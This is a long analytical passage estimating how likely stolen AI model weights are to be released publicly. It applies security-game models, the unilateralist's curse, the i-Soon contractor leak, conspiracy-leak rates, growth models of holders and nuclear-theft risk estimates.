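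Holders of stolen weights would not necessarily behave as well as the people in those experiments. In Varian's version of the weakest-link game, players who can see what the others have done settle on the highest effort that the least committed player will match. If they all choose at once, several outcomes are stable, including very low effort by everyone, because effort above the minimum achieves nothing. Rival intelligence services do not show each other their security arrangements, so their situation is closer to the game in which everyone chooses at once.

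Varian also finds that the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on its least committed member, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. In his model, adding identical members does not change reliability, but adding varied ones reduces it, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort difficult or places little value on secrecy. Later holders of stolen weights are likely to vary in this way. A national laboratory and a gang of hackers, for example, have different budgets and different reasons to keep the weights secret.

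Precautions by the second-weakest holder also reduce the total risk, so secrecy does not follow the weakest-link rule exactly. Kunreuther and Heal's model fits secrecy better. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its own passengers' checked bags, knowing that it will also carry unscreened bags transferred from other airlines. The bag containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta, went through Frankfurt and reached the plane in London, and nobody inspected it in Frankfurt or London.

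In their numerical example, there are two airlines, and a bomb would cost either of them 1,000. An airline that does not screen bags has a 20% chance of a loss from its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, so it is worth paying for. If the other airline does not, screening saves only 180, because a transferred bag would sometimes have caused the loss anyway, so it is not worth paying for. Both airlines might therefore screen, or neither might, and in either case neither would gain by changing its decision alone. Each airline's expected loss is 185 if both screen and 280 if neither does.

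The incentive is even weaker in a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same figures, it is worth paying up to 200 to protect an isolated machine, but only up to about 77 to protect one with nine unprotected neighbours. This limit falls towards zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows.

Public release resembles the network more than the airlines, because one holder's leak ends secrecy for all of them. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to agents that differ from one another and to events that can happen only once, both of which fit stolen weights. Holder D has a 10% release probability. If nobody else could leak the weights, perfect security would be worth 10% of the value D puts on secrecy. Given the risks of the other four holders, it is worth 7.4%. If the others were instead ten holders at 20% each, it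 would be worth 1.1%.

Kunreuther and Heal suggest ways out of the bad outcome, such as fines, inspections and an industry association whose members refuse bags from airlines that do not screen. No such body exists for thieves in different countries. Within one country, a government could refuse copies to any agency that failed an inspection, or punish an agency that lost its copy. That authority may not be enough, though. A company also has authority over its divisions, and a single trader in Singapore still brought down Barings, a British bank.

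### Whether a holder grows careless once others have copies

These models imply that a holder will take less care when it thinks others are likely to leak the weights. The effect ranges from slight with a few careful holders to severe with many careless ones. Holders also have less reason to take care when there are many of them, because a leak is harder to trace, and when rivals already have the weights, because there is less of an advantage to protect.

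One could reply that a state would still want to keep as much of its advantage as it can, since sharing the model with two other holders is far better than sharing it with everyone. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a successful theft could wipe out years of a rival's technological lead. A state that had worked so hard to catch up would not want to give every other country the same gain.

China's treatment of its own AI supports this reply to some extent. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology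 of large models trained on the country's key sensitive data among the proposed prohibitions. The draft makes the same distinction between holders and users. It would restrict the deployment abroad of models that contain controlled technology, but would leave foreigners free to query models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

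The policy is not settled, however. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, also called for openness and sharing in AI, and Chinese companies have continued to publish strong models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the same speech called for security and controllability, and argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. In any case, these rules are for Chinese technology. A stolen American model would reveal no Chinese secrets, so a government might guard it less closely than its own models.

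Not everyone who receives a copy from a state will necessarily share its wish for exclusivity, either. The state benefits from the model's scarcity, while a contractor benefits from its fee and a proxy from whatever it can do with the model before anyone stops it. Later holders are therefore the most likely to be careless, unless the state makes their fees or their freedom depend on keeping the file safe.

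### Restraint as a second weak link

Security cannot prevent a release if the holder wants one. Any holder can publish the weights over the objections of all the others, so even if the whole group has excellent security, the weights may still become public because one member lacks restraint.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even if every member means well. The paper calls the problem the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). The highest bid tends to come from whoever has most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the person who acts alone tends to be whoever has most overestimated the benefit of acting.

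In their model, N people each consider an action whose true value is V. Nobody knows V, so each person relies on an estimate, which is V plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. When V is negative, a person wrongly acts if their error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. If each person has a chance p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for leaks by several equally risky holders.

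The table applies this to a one-off decision whether to publish a model. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so a true value of −1 means publication is harmful by about the size of a typical error.

| People able to publish | True value −1 | True value −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 68.4% |

If four people each make the right choice 84% of the time, there is an even chance that at least one of them will choose wrongly. When the harm is more obvious, at a true value of −2, it takes many more people to make publication likely.

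People who know about the curse can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four people should act only on an estimate above 1, if the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. That rule lowers the 49.9% in the table to 8.8%. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend majority votes, which work well in the model but are hard to imagine among thieves who may not know who the others are.

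The assumption of good will does not fit thieves, who would mostly act in their own interests. The arithmetic still works if V is what a holder would gain from publication, but holders then differ in their circumstances as well as their errors, and some may have a real reason to publish. It is also doubtful that holders judge independently. Agencies of one government read the same intelligence and answer to the same leader, so they are likely to be right or wrong together. That makes the chance that at least one of them publishes lower than in the table.

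The number of people able to publish the weights may be much larger than the number of holders, because an organisation is one holder but every employee who can copy the file can decide separately whether to publish it. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War to the press, was one of many people with clearance to read them, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that most of the others would have thought the leak a bad idea. Controls on who can copy the file therefore reduce both the risk of theft and the risk of unilateral publication.

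Ellsberg is also the best example for those who think the word "curse" is unfair. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, argues that people who acted without general consent have usually done good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede in the original paper that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable, and that the curse may have offset too much deference to authority in the past. Whoever is right about whether unilateral acts are good, the objection does not make them rarer, and an engineer persuaded by it would be more likely to publish the weights.

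### Motives for publishing and for holding back

Someone might publish the weights out of principle. In the late 1970s, the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and printed it because they believed nuclear secrecy left policy to a small security elite. They knew this could help other countries build the weapon, but judged that the benefits outweighed that risk. Several governments already knew how the bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. The magazine had to reconstruct the secret, but an employee who believed that no government should have a monopoly on powerful AI could reason the same way and would only need to upload a file.

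Criminals might demand money from the developer to keep the weights private. If the developer refused, they would have a reason to publish, so that their next victim would take them seriously. Even if it paid, it could not check that they had deleted every copy. But selling access may be more profitable than extortion. 林 links the Fireworks intrusion to a trade in which criminals resell unauthorised access to language models, and nobody would pay them for access to a model that was free to download.

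A government might embarrass a rival by publishing its model, as the Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group, embarrassed the United States by publishing its hacking tools. It might also publish the model to destroy the rival's lead. A country that is far behind in AI and lacks the chips to make much use of the model loses little if everyone gets it, while the leading country loses the income and military advantage of having it alone. Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it on a large scale.

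A company might even publish a modified version of a stolen model under its own name, for prestige or to win customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Webster names DeepSeek and Moonshot among the Chinese companies whose open-weight models compete with closed American ones. If Anthropic is right, these two companies copied a rival's abilities and were also willing to give models away. But they did not have Claude's weights, and publishing stolen weights as one's own is riskier because the developer may be able to recognise its model.

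Most of these motives compete with the benefits of keeping the weights private. Publication ends any advantage over third countries, any income from selling copies, and any bargaining power from threatening to publish. It may expose the theft and provoke retaliation. It also gives the model to the publisher's enemies, including criminals who could use it to attack the publisher's computer networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that thieves would be free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that encourage AI companies to deploy their models safely. That is true of an anonymous group, but a government has a reputation and can suffer sanctions. For most governments most of the time, the reasons against publishing are probably stronger than the reasons for it.

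The balance can change suddenly. A war or a collapse in relations could persuade a government to publish a model that it had guarded for years. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, similarly abandoned secrecy because of war. He realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an enormous explosion and resolved to tell no one, but when war broke out he thought Germany might be working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off the British bomb project.

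The holder with the best security may therefore not be the safest. Suppose A, the most secure of the five invented holders, belongs to a government that has a 10% chance of deciding to publish the weights in a year of crisis. A's release probability rises from 1% to 10.9%, and the group's rises from 33.6% to 40.3%, although no holder's security has changed.

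## How one holder becomes many

The calculations so far assumed a fixed group of holders. A theft adds only one holder, so the later risk depends on how often that holder passes the weights on and how often someone takes a copy from it. No theft of weights has been documented, so the closest evidence comes from other digital goods that states share with each other and with contractors, mainly hacking tools, software flaws and stolen data.

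### Routes to another copy

A spy agency might first share the weights with the rest of its own government. China already does this with flaws that let hackers into computer systems. *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a series of reports by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, says that companies in China must report any flaw they find within 48 hours, and that these reports go into databases open to all the relevant security agencies. If a government treated stolen weights the same way, one theft would supply several agencies.

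The most useful flaws seem to circulate less widely. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, by the security company HarfangLab, examines leaked files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government customers. In one chat, people at i-Soon discuss flaws that researchers found for the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. They expect the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, to give the flaws to Jiangsu and other strong provinces, but not to every province. HarfangLab infers that the provinces then pass such flaws to contractors. A single conversation is thin evidence, but weights could plausibly spread the same way, with a ministry choosing a few recipients and each recipient choosing its own.

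A national AI company is another likely recipient, because it has the chips. The government would have to give the company the weights if it wanted the model retrained or adapted to domestic hardware, because query access would not be enough. The company's engineers would then have a copy, and the company, which competes commercially, might want to keep it after the government's job was done.

A contractor needs its own copy of the weights only if it works on its own machines. i-Soon ran operations from its offices but also sent experts to its customers' premises. A government that required its contractors to do all the work on government premises could use their skills without making them holders.

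A holder may also send copies abroad to an ally or a paying customer, as the A. Q. Khan network did with Pakistani centrifuge technology. It might give a copy to a proxy as payment or as a weapon.

Copies can also spread through theft, which a holder doesn't choose and may never discover. An employee who takes a copy home becomes a new holder without the employer's knowledge, and could sell the file, as insiders have sold hacking tools. Outsiders can also steal from a thief. In one case, hackers broke into a workstation and a rented server used by someone they believed to be connected with Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group. According to BeyondMachines' *North Korean hacker group Kimsuky allegedly breached, data leaked*, the hackers found the complete source code of the South Korean foreign ministry's email platform, and everything they took ended up on a website that hosts leaked data.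 DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* reports that the leaked data also contained code for a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer.

The operator's link to Kimsuky is an allegation, but a foreign ministry's software did go from the operator's machines to strangers, who leaked it. A frontier model would be harder to lose this way, because terabytes of weights do not fit easily on one person's workstation and take longer to copy out unnoticed.

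### A contractor with 43 government customers

On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user posted more than 570 of i-Soon's internal files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The files included contract books, staff lists, product descriptions and chat messages. In March 2025 American prosecutors announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, the defendants included two police officers and hackers who worked freelance or for i-Soon.

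The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* summarises one of the indictments, which concerns i-Soon alone. Prosecutors allege that between about 2016 and 2023, i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. They also allege that it charged the bureaus between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and that it had over 100 employees at times. All ten defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, so no court had tested the allegations.

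The leaked files support the general picture. BfV found that i-Soon's contract books sort its customers into public security, state security, the military and other companies, many of them similar to i-Soon. BfV adds that such firms may have many subcontractors of their own for work such as writing malware. A Chinese government spokesperson denied any links to the activities in the files, but HarfangLab notes that i-Soon employees who spoke to the Associated Press did not dispute that the files were real.

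i-Soon is also one company among many. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from twelve other countries co-signed, names three more. It links them to intrusions into telecommunications networks that the security industry calls Salt Typhoon, and states that they serve multiple units of the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. NCSC's *UK and allies expose China tech companies enabling cyber campaign*, a statement by Britain's cyber security agency, places the three in a wider trade that includes data brokers and hackers for hire.

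These sources show that a state may have dozens of bureaus and companies that would have a use for a stolen model, but not that each would receive the file. i-Soon's customers mostly bought stolen data or software, and a bureau that wants the contents of an inbox does not need the tools used to open it.

If i-Soon had model weights to sell, some of its habits would spread copies to more holders. The indictment alleges that it hacked some victims on its own initiative and then offered the data to different bureaus. BfV describes it collecting more data than a contract required, presumably to sell the surplus elsewhere. In one chat, i-Soon offered customers a sample of data about NATO's secretary general, but they were not interested. A contractor that received a model for one customer's project would have an obvious reason to offer it to the next customer, with or without the state's approval.

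HarfangLab also found that i-Soon may have delivered one of its spying programs with full source code and operator training. The program is probably a version of ShadowPad, malware that many Chinese-speaking hacking groups use, and HarfangLab suggests that such sales explain how so many groups got their own variants. Source code is a fair comparison for model weights because a buyer who has it can run, alter and copy the program without the seller. i-Soon itself apparently had no Linux malware of its own and obtained some from partners, possibly including Chengdu 404, a company it later faced in court.

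This trade makes it hard for outsiders to count holders. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* connects the company with RedAlpha, RedHotel and Poison Carp, three names researchers had used to track Chinese state-sponsored hacking. An analyst who treated each name as a separate organisation would have overcounted. Attributing all use of ShadowPad to a single group would have led to an undercount, because more than one group used it.

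### How well i-Soon guarded its own secrets

i-Soon looked like a trustworthy partner on paper. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reports that Sichuan's provincial government had named it one of the top 30 information security companies. It had a confidentiality office and certificates that allowed it to do classified work. BfV describes a list of the employees who handled confidential material, with a column for relatives and contacts overseas. The column is blank for everyone listed, so i-Soon may have excluded anyone with relatives or contacts abroad.

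The company was sloppier in practice. Staff discussed attacks and named victims in instant messages, and the company used the malware it sold to customers in its own operations. Employees complained of low pay and poor conditions. According to Space War, salesmen planned to pay kickbacks to people involved in sales to the police. Staff willing to pay bribes might also take one to hand over a file.

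Nobody has publicly established who leaked the files. HarfangLab argues that the chat logs and phone screenshots must have come from a hacker or from someone with administrator access to i-Soon's systems. Its analyst favours a foreign hacking group but admits that this opinion has no factual basis. The other common suspect is an angry employee. If the files had been stolen weights, a leak by a hacker would be re-theft and a leak by an employee would be insider theft. i-Soon's certificates and vetting did not prevent the leak.

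However, the leak contained no source code, according to OSSIR (2024), a set of conference slides on the affair. i-Soon may have protected its tools better than its documents, or the leaker may have wanted only to embarrass the company. The leak is therefore strong evidence that a vetted contractor can lose its internal records, but much weaker evidence that it would lose a model.

Contractors may also suffer little when they are exposed. HarfangLab observes that Chengdu 404 was still operating years after American prosecutors had named it in an indictment. China's government responded to the i-Soon leak by making data about government contracts a state secret, which raises the penalty for future leakers but does not improve contractors' security. BfV also notes that agencies that outsource hacking no longer have to think about operational security themselves. An agency that outsourced work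 on a stolen model might likewise leave the model's protection to the contractor.

### The people inside each holder

A holder's release probability depends partly on how many of its people can copy the file. If each of m people has an independent chance p of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, the same formula as for separate holders.

The best-known attempt to measure p comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a plot such as a faked moon landing could stay secret. He assumed that the participants mostly want to keep the secret, that they leak independently, and that one leak is enough to expose everything. If N people take part throughout, the chance of exposure within t years is

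L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Grimes estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and solved for p.

| Secret | People involved, at most | Years to exposure | Estimated p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, exposed by Edward Snowden | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
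| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

He then used the lowest figure, the one most favorable to the conspirators. Even so, to keep the risk of exposure below 5%, a plot can include only about 2,500 people if it lasts five years, and 125 if it lasts a century. If a plot included all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, the chance of exposure would pass 95% in under four years.

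The estimates of p are weak. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that there are only three, all from large American institutions, and that the PRISM figure counts the agency's whole workforce as knowing the secret. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that p could instead be too high, because Grimes looked only at secrets that came out and nobody knows how many never did. Grimes acknowledges both problems and thinks his inflated headcounts matter more.

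Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, reported misconduct at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. Hagen replies that they were still insiders. For a holder of stolen weights, this is a reason to count everyone who could reach the file, including system administrators and cleaners with the right keys, and not only the people who work on the model.

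A holder with 50 such people would have an annual leak probability of 0.02% at Grimes's lowest rate and 1.2% at the highest. With 500 people the range would be 0.2% to 11.5%, and with 5,000 it would be 2% to 71%. These figures probably describe the exposure of a secret rather than the release of weights. Whitehurst exposed a secret by telling people about it. Someone who tells a newspaper that an agency has stolen a model reveals the theft, but releasing the weights would require copying a very large file past whatever controls the agency has. Grimes's rates are therefore a better guide to how soon a theft becomes known than to how soon the model becomes public. The number of people matters for release too. When the risk is low, halving the number who can copy the file roughly halves the danger from insiders.

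The paper's mathematics also contained an error that matters for growing groups. To account for conspirators dying, Grimes put a changing number of people into a formula that is valid only for a constant number. Some of his curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure rising and then falling. Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out the error in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, comparing it to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the leak rate over time as the number of people changes. His main results did not change because they had assumed constant numbers.

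The original formula in effect applies the final number of people to the whole period. That understates the risk for a shrinking group, as Grimes and the journal's editor acknowledged, and overstates it for a growing one.

### A model of growth

Risk accumulates across holders in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that there is one holder at first and every holder has a release rate λ of 2% a year. If no one else obtains the weights, the chance of a release within five years is 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

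If the number of holders doubles every year along a smooth curve, there are exp(gt) holders after t years, where the growth rate g is ln 2, or 0.693 a year. The total number of holder-years is (exp(gt) − 1) ÷ g. Over five years, the number of holders rises from 1 to 32, and the total is 31 ÷ 0.693, or 44.7 holder-years. At 2% per holder-year, the accumulated rate is 0.894, so the chance of a release is 59%. Grimes's uncorrected method would have treated all 32 holders as present from the first day and given 96%.

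Real transfers do not follow a smooth curve. A holder might share the weights within a month or sit on them for years. To represent this, suppose that each holder creates new ones at random moments, at the same average pace g. Let S(t) be the chance that a process starting with one holder gets through t years without a release. In the first short interval, the holder may release the weights, at rate λ, or create another holder, at rate g. If it creates another, both lines of descent must then stay private, and the chance of that is S × S. This gives the equation

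dS/dt = −(g + λ)S + gS²

and its solution, with S = 1 at the start, is

S(t) = (g + λ) ÷ (g + λ exp((g + λ)t))

For five years S is 0.509, so the chance of a release is 49%.

| Years since the theft | One holder throughout | Smooth doubling | Random growth, same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 18.3% | 17.4% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 59.1% | 49.1% |
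| 10 | 18.1% | over 99.9% | 97.2% |

Random growth gives a lower chance of release than steady growth with the same average number of holders. Ignoring releases, the average after five years is 32, but there is a 27% chance of ten or fewer, because a delay before the first transfer also delays every transfer that follows from it. There is also a 14% chance of 64 or more, because the number sometimes grows quickly early on. Cases with many holders raise the average number a great deal but raise the chance of a release by less, since a release is already likely with 32 holders and its probability cannot exceed 100%. Cases with few holders lower that chance substantially. Uncertainty about a risk that all holders share lowers the combined chance of release for the same reason.

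Both versions assume that later holders are as careful as the first. If every later holder had a release rate of 5%, smooth doubling would give an 88% chance of release within five years. Both also assume that holders fail independently, which probably overstates the total risk when they all serve one government.

Timing matters at least as much. If the number of holders doubles smoothly, just over half of the holder-years fall in the fifth year, and the chance of a release within two years is only 8.3%. Most of the risk from sharing therefore comes after the model has lost some of its value, unless the thief hands out many copies at the start.

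### Why a thief might keep its copy to itself

Nobody has evidence that the number of holders would double every year, and it could not do so for long. Ten years of doubling would produce 1,024 holders, far more than the number of organisations likely to have the chips to run a frontier model at scale. If doubling stopped after three years, with eight holders, the chance of public release within five years would be 41% instead of 59%.

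The need for computing power limits demand for copies of the weights more than demand for query access. A provincial police bureau with no data centre gains little from a file it cannot run. It would be better off with query access, which also suits the state. If a state keeps two copies, each with a 2% chance of release a year, and lets 43 bureaus query the model, the chance of a release within five years is 18%. If it instead gave all 43 bureaus their own copies on the first day, and they were just as careful, the chance would be 99%.

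i-Soon's catalogue suggests that such arrangements are practical even for a mediocre contractor. It offered one of its email analysis platforms both as a hosted service and for installation on the customer's own machines. Some products came with one-year licences. A platform for running hacking operations required authorisation for every tool that a user downloaded and kept a log of the downloads, and according to BfV it also had a kill switch with which it could irrevocably destroy itself.

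Holders also have reason to hoard the weights for secrecy, because every recipient is another organisation through which the developer might learn of the theft. Intelligence services have experience in limiting who knows what. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the American military's liaison with the CIA in the early 1960s, on how planners divided up information so that no single leak would reveal much. Hagen thinks the record of such agencies gives little support to the common belief that someone always talks.

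Giving each person only part of a secret limits what any one of them can leak. This protects model weights less well than it protects a covert operation, because an administrator who can copy the model can usually copy all of it. A state could split the stored file among several custodians, but the parts have to come together on the machines that run the model.

Query access has drawbacks. An army unit whose computers are cut off from outside networks cannot send questions to another agency's data centre, and a spy agency may not want the police to see what it asks. i-Soon's customers could choose installation on their own premises, presumably because some of them wanted it. A single hosted model is also a more attractive target and has more user accounts for a thief to exploit. If serving 43 bureaus doubled the release rate of both copies, the five-year chance of release would rise from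 18% to 33%, still far below the 99% for giving every bureau a copy.

Hoarding also limits the spread of the weights only while it continues. A state that has kept two copies for three years can hand out more in an afternoon if a war begins or a new minister wants faster results, and it cannot count on getting those copies back.

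## What nuclear security estimates show

Nuclear security specialists have long estimated how likely something dangerous is to escape from any one of many guarded places. Most of their work concerns the two bomb fuels, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Police have caught people with stolen uranium and plutonium, so the specialists have evidence that nobody has for stolen weights. Smugglers have also passed on designs for weapons and uranium enrichment machines. These designs are more like weights than the materials are, because anyone who has them can copy them.

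### Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) estimates the chance that terrorists set off a nuclear bomb somewhere in the world. Bunn assumes that two groups are capable enough to have some chance of success, and that each has a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year, which comes to 0.6 attempts a year. In the model, a group can steal a weapon or nuclear material as outsiders, recruit an insider to steal it, buy it from an earlier thief, or persuade a government to hand it over.

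| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it then succeeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a government | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Any route | | | 20% |

An attempt therefore has a 20% chance of obtaining a weapon or material. Bunn gives the group a 40% chance of turning what it has into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that one attempt leads to an attack is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%. With 0.6 attempts a year, the annual chance of an attack is 1 − (1 − 0.056)⁰·⁶, or 3.4%, and the chance over ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰, or 29%.

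Bunn offers these inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. Informed estimates of the risk over a decade ranged from 1% to 50% at the time. There is a little evidence for some of the inputs. Three to six known attempts in 15 years would suggest an annual chance of 10% to 20% for each group, and Bunn uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. The 5% for governments rests on reasoning like Banerjee's about states and stolen models. A government would be giving its most powerful weapon to people it could not control, and investigators might trace the material back to it.

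Bunn's inputs give a 12.5% chance per year, or 74% over ten years, that a group gets a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. The 74% is a better comparison for the public release of weights than the 29%, because nobody has to build anything before uploading a file. The 29% is lower only because it also accounts for the difficulty of building and delivering a bomb.

Bunn also thinks a few groups will make a few attempts at theft and target the sites with the weakest security. Bunn considers this more realistic and rejects the fixed probability of theft that some earlier models used for each site and that the series formula uses for each holder. With a fixed probability, total risk rises almost in proportion to the number of sites. If thieves instead target the weakest sites, extra sites matter mostly because one of them may be weak enough to rob. The amount of material at each site matters much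 less, since a store with enough for a thousand bombs is only a little more dangerous than one with enough for ten.

Both approaches are useful in estimates for stolen weights, because a shortage of skilled thieves limits thefts but not accidents.

The model's main use is to compare remedies. In one example, better security at nuclear sites halves the chance that either kind of theft succeeds, makes black-market purchases 40% less likely to succeed and deters a fifth of attempts. The ten-year risk falls from 29% to 14%. In another, counterterrorism eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40% less likely to succeed. Bunn reports that this lowers the ten-year risk to 9.4%, but that figure appears to be a mistake, because he applies the 40% cut to the annual risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% risk per attempt. The correct figure is about 15%, which makes the two remedies almost equally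 effective.

### Mueller's chain of obstacles

Mueller (2009), a political scientist at Ohio State University, argues in *Atomic Obsession* that governments greatly exaggerate the danger of nuclear terrorism. In a talk quoted in Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?*, he called the likelihood that terrorists would come up with an atomic bomb "vanishingly small". They would have to get the material, avoid police stings and betrayal, recruit experts, build the bomb and move it to the target, and failure at any point would end the plot. Mueller counts 20 obstacles. If a group had an even chance of clearing each, it would clear them all about once in a million attempts.

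The result depends heavily on how many obstacles one counts and how hard each is. Michael Levi, whose analysis of terrorist plots Mueller draws on, calculated that ten obstacles with an 80% chance of success at each would give an 11% chance of success overall. Bunn's estimate of 5.6% per attempt is between Mueller's and Levi's, but much closer to Levi's.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that clearing one obstacle doesn't change the chance of clearing the next. A group that has stolen uranium and smuggled it across two borders is probably more competent than average, so it is more likely to clear the remaining obstacles. Suppose the average chance of clearing each of the 20 obstacles is still 50%, but one group in ten has a 90% chance each time. Such a group would clear them all 12% of the time. A group picked at random would succeed 1.2% of the time, more than 10,000 times as often as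 Mueller's figure implies.

Experience since 2006 does little to settle the disagreement. Terrorists have not exploded a nuclear bomb, but even with Bunn's annual risk of 3.4%, there was an even chance of no attack in those 20 years. Someone who in 2006 thought Bunn's inputs and a risk close to zero were equally likely to be right should now give Bunn's inputs a probability of one third.

Mueller's reasoning about a chain of obstacles could apply to the first theft of a frontier model, because many things must go right for an outsider to steal one. Whether or not he is right about terrorists, the reasoning is less reassuring about what happens after the theft. A holder that already has the weights and wants to publish them faces few obstacles, and an accidental release requires no plan.

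### What seizures leave out

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. According to Nuclear Engineering International, governments reported 4,626 incidents between 1993 and the end of 2025. Of these, 359 were definitely or probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 1,120 had an unclear motive, and 3,147 were probably unconnected with either. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) adds that only 14% involved nuclear material. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry, medicine or laboratories, and these sources cannot fuel a nuclear bomb.

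The totals depend on what governments choose to report. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, but the increase came from late reports of older events. The IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded.

Cases involving bomb material are much rarer. Stanev and Fetter, in *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control*, list 21 well-documented seizures between 1992 and 2015, totaling 19.7 kg, nearly all of it uranium. Seven involved more than a kilogram each, most recently at Elektrostal in Russia in 2000. According to Physics Today, most seizures in the IAEA's records involved only grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994. An IAEA article lists 16 confirmed cases, none of which involved enough material for even a crude weapon. The agency's count is probably lower because some governments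 will not confirm incidents on their territory.

A seizure shows that someone lost material, but many losses never lead to a seizure. Bunn notes that no known case of stolen bomb material appears to have involved a real buyer. Buyers may be hard to find, or thieves who have buyers may not get caught. Owners also do not always notice a loss. According to *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, a worker at the Luch laboratory near Moscow took about 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in small amounts in 1992, and the police found it by chance.

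Nuclear accounts are too imprecise to reveal every theft. Stanev and Fetter report that the United States made or acquired 111,700 kg of plutonium but can account for only 109,300 kg. They attribute the 2,400 kg gap to errors in estimating production and waste, and know of no evidence of theft. By the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kg per explosive device, that much plutonium would be enough for 300 bombs.

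To estimate how much nuclear material is outside official control, Stanev and Fetter look at the share of other illegal goods that authorities seize. That share is 6–16% for heroin in the United States, 24–43% for cocaine, 4–19% for African ivory and 6–20% for stolen art. If the share is similar for nuclear material, the 20 kg seized is a small part of the total. Combining several methods, and allowing for parcels larger than any yet found, they estimate that 90 to 250 kg remains missing. They call their own assumptions highly questionable, and adding one case they had left out, a 1998 attempt to divert 18.5 kg from a Russian plant, raises the range to 100–430 kg.

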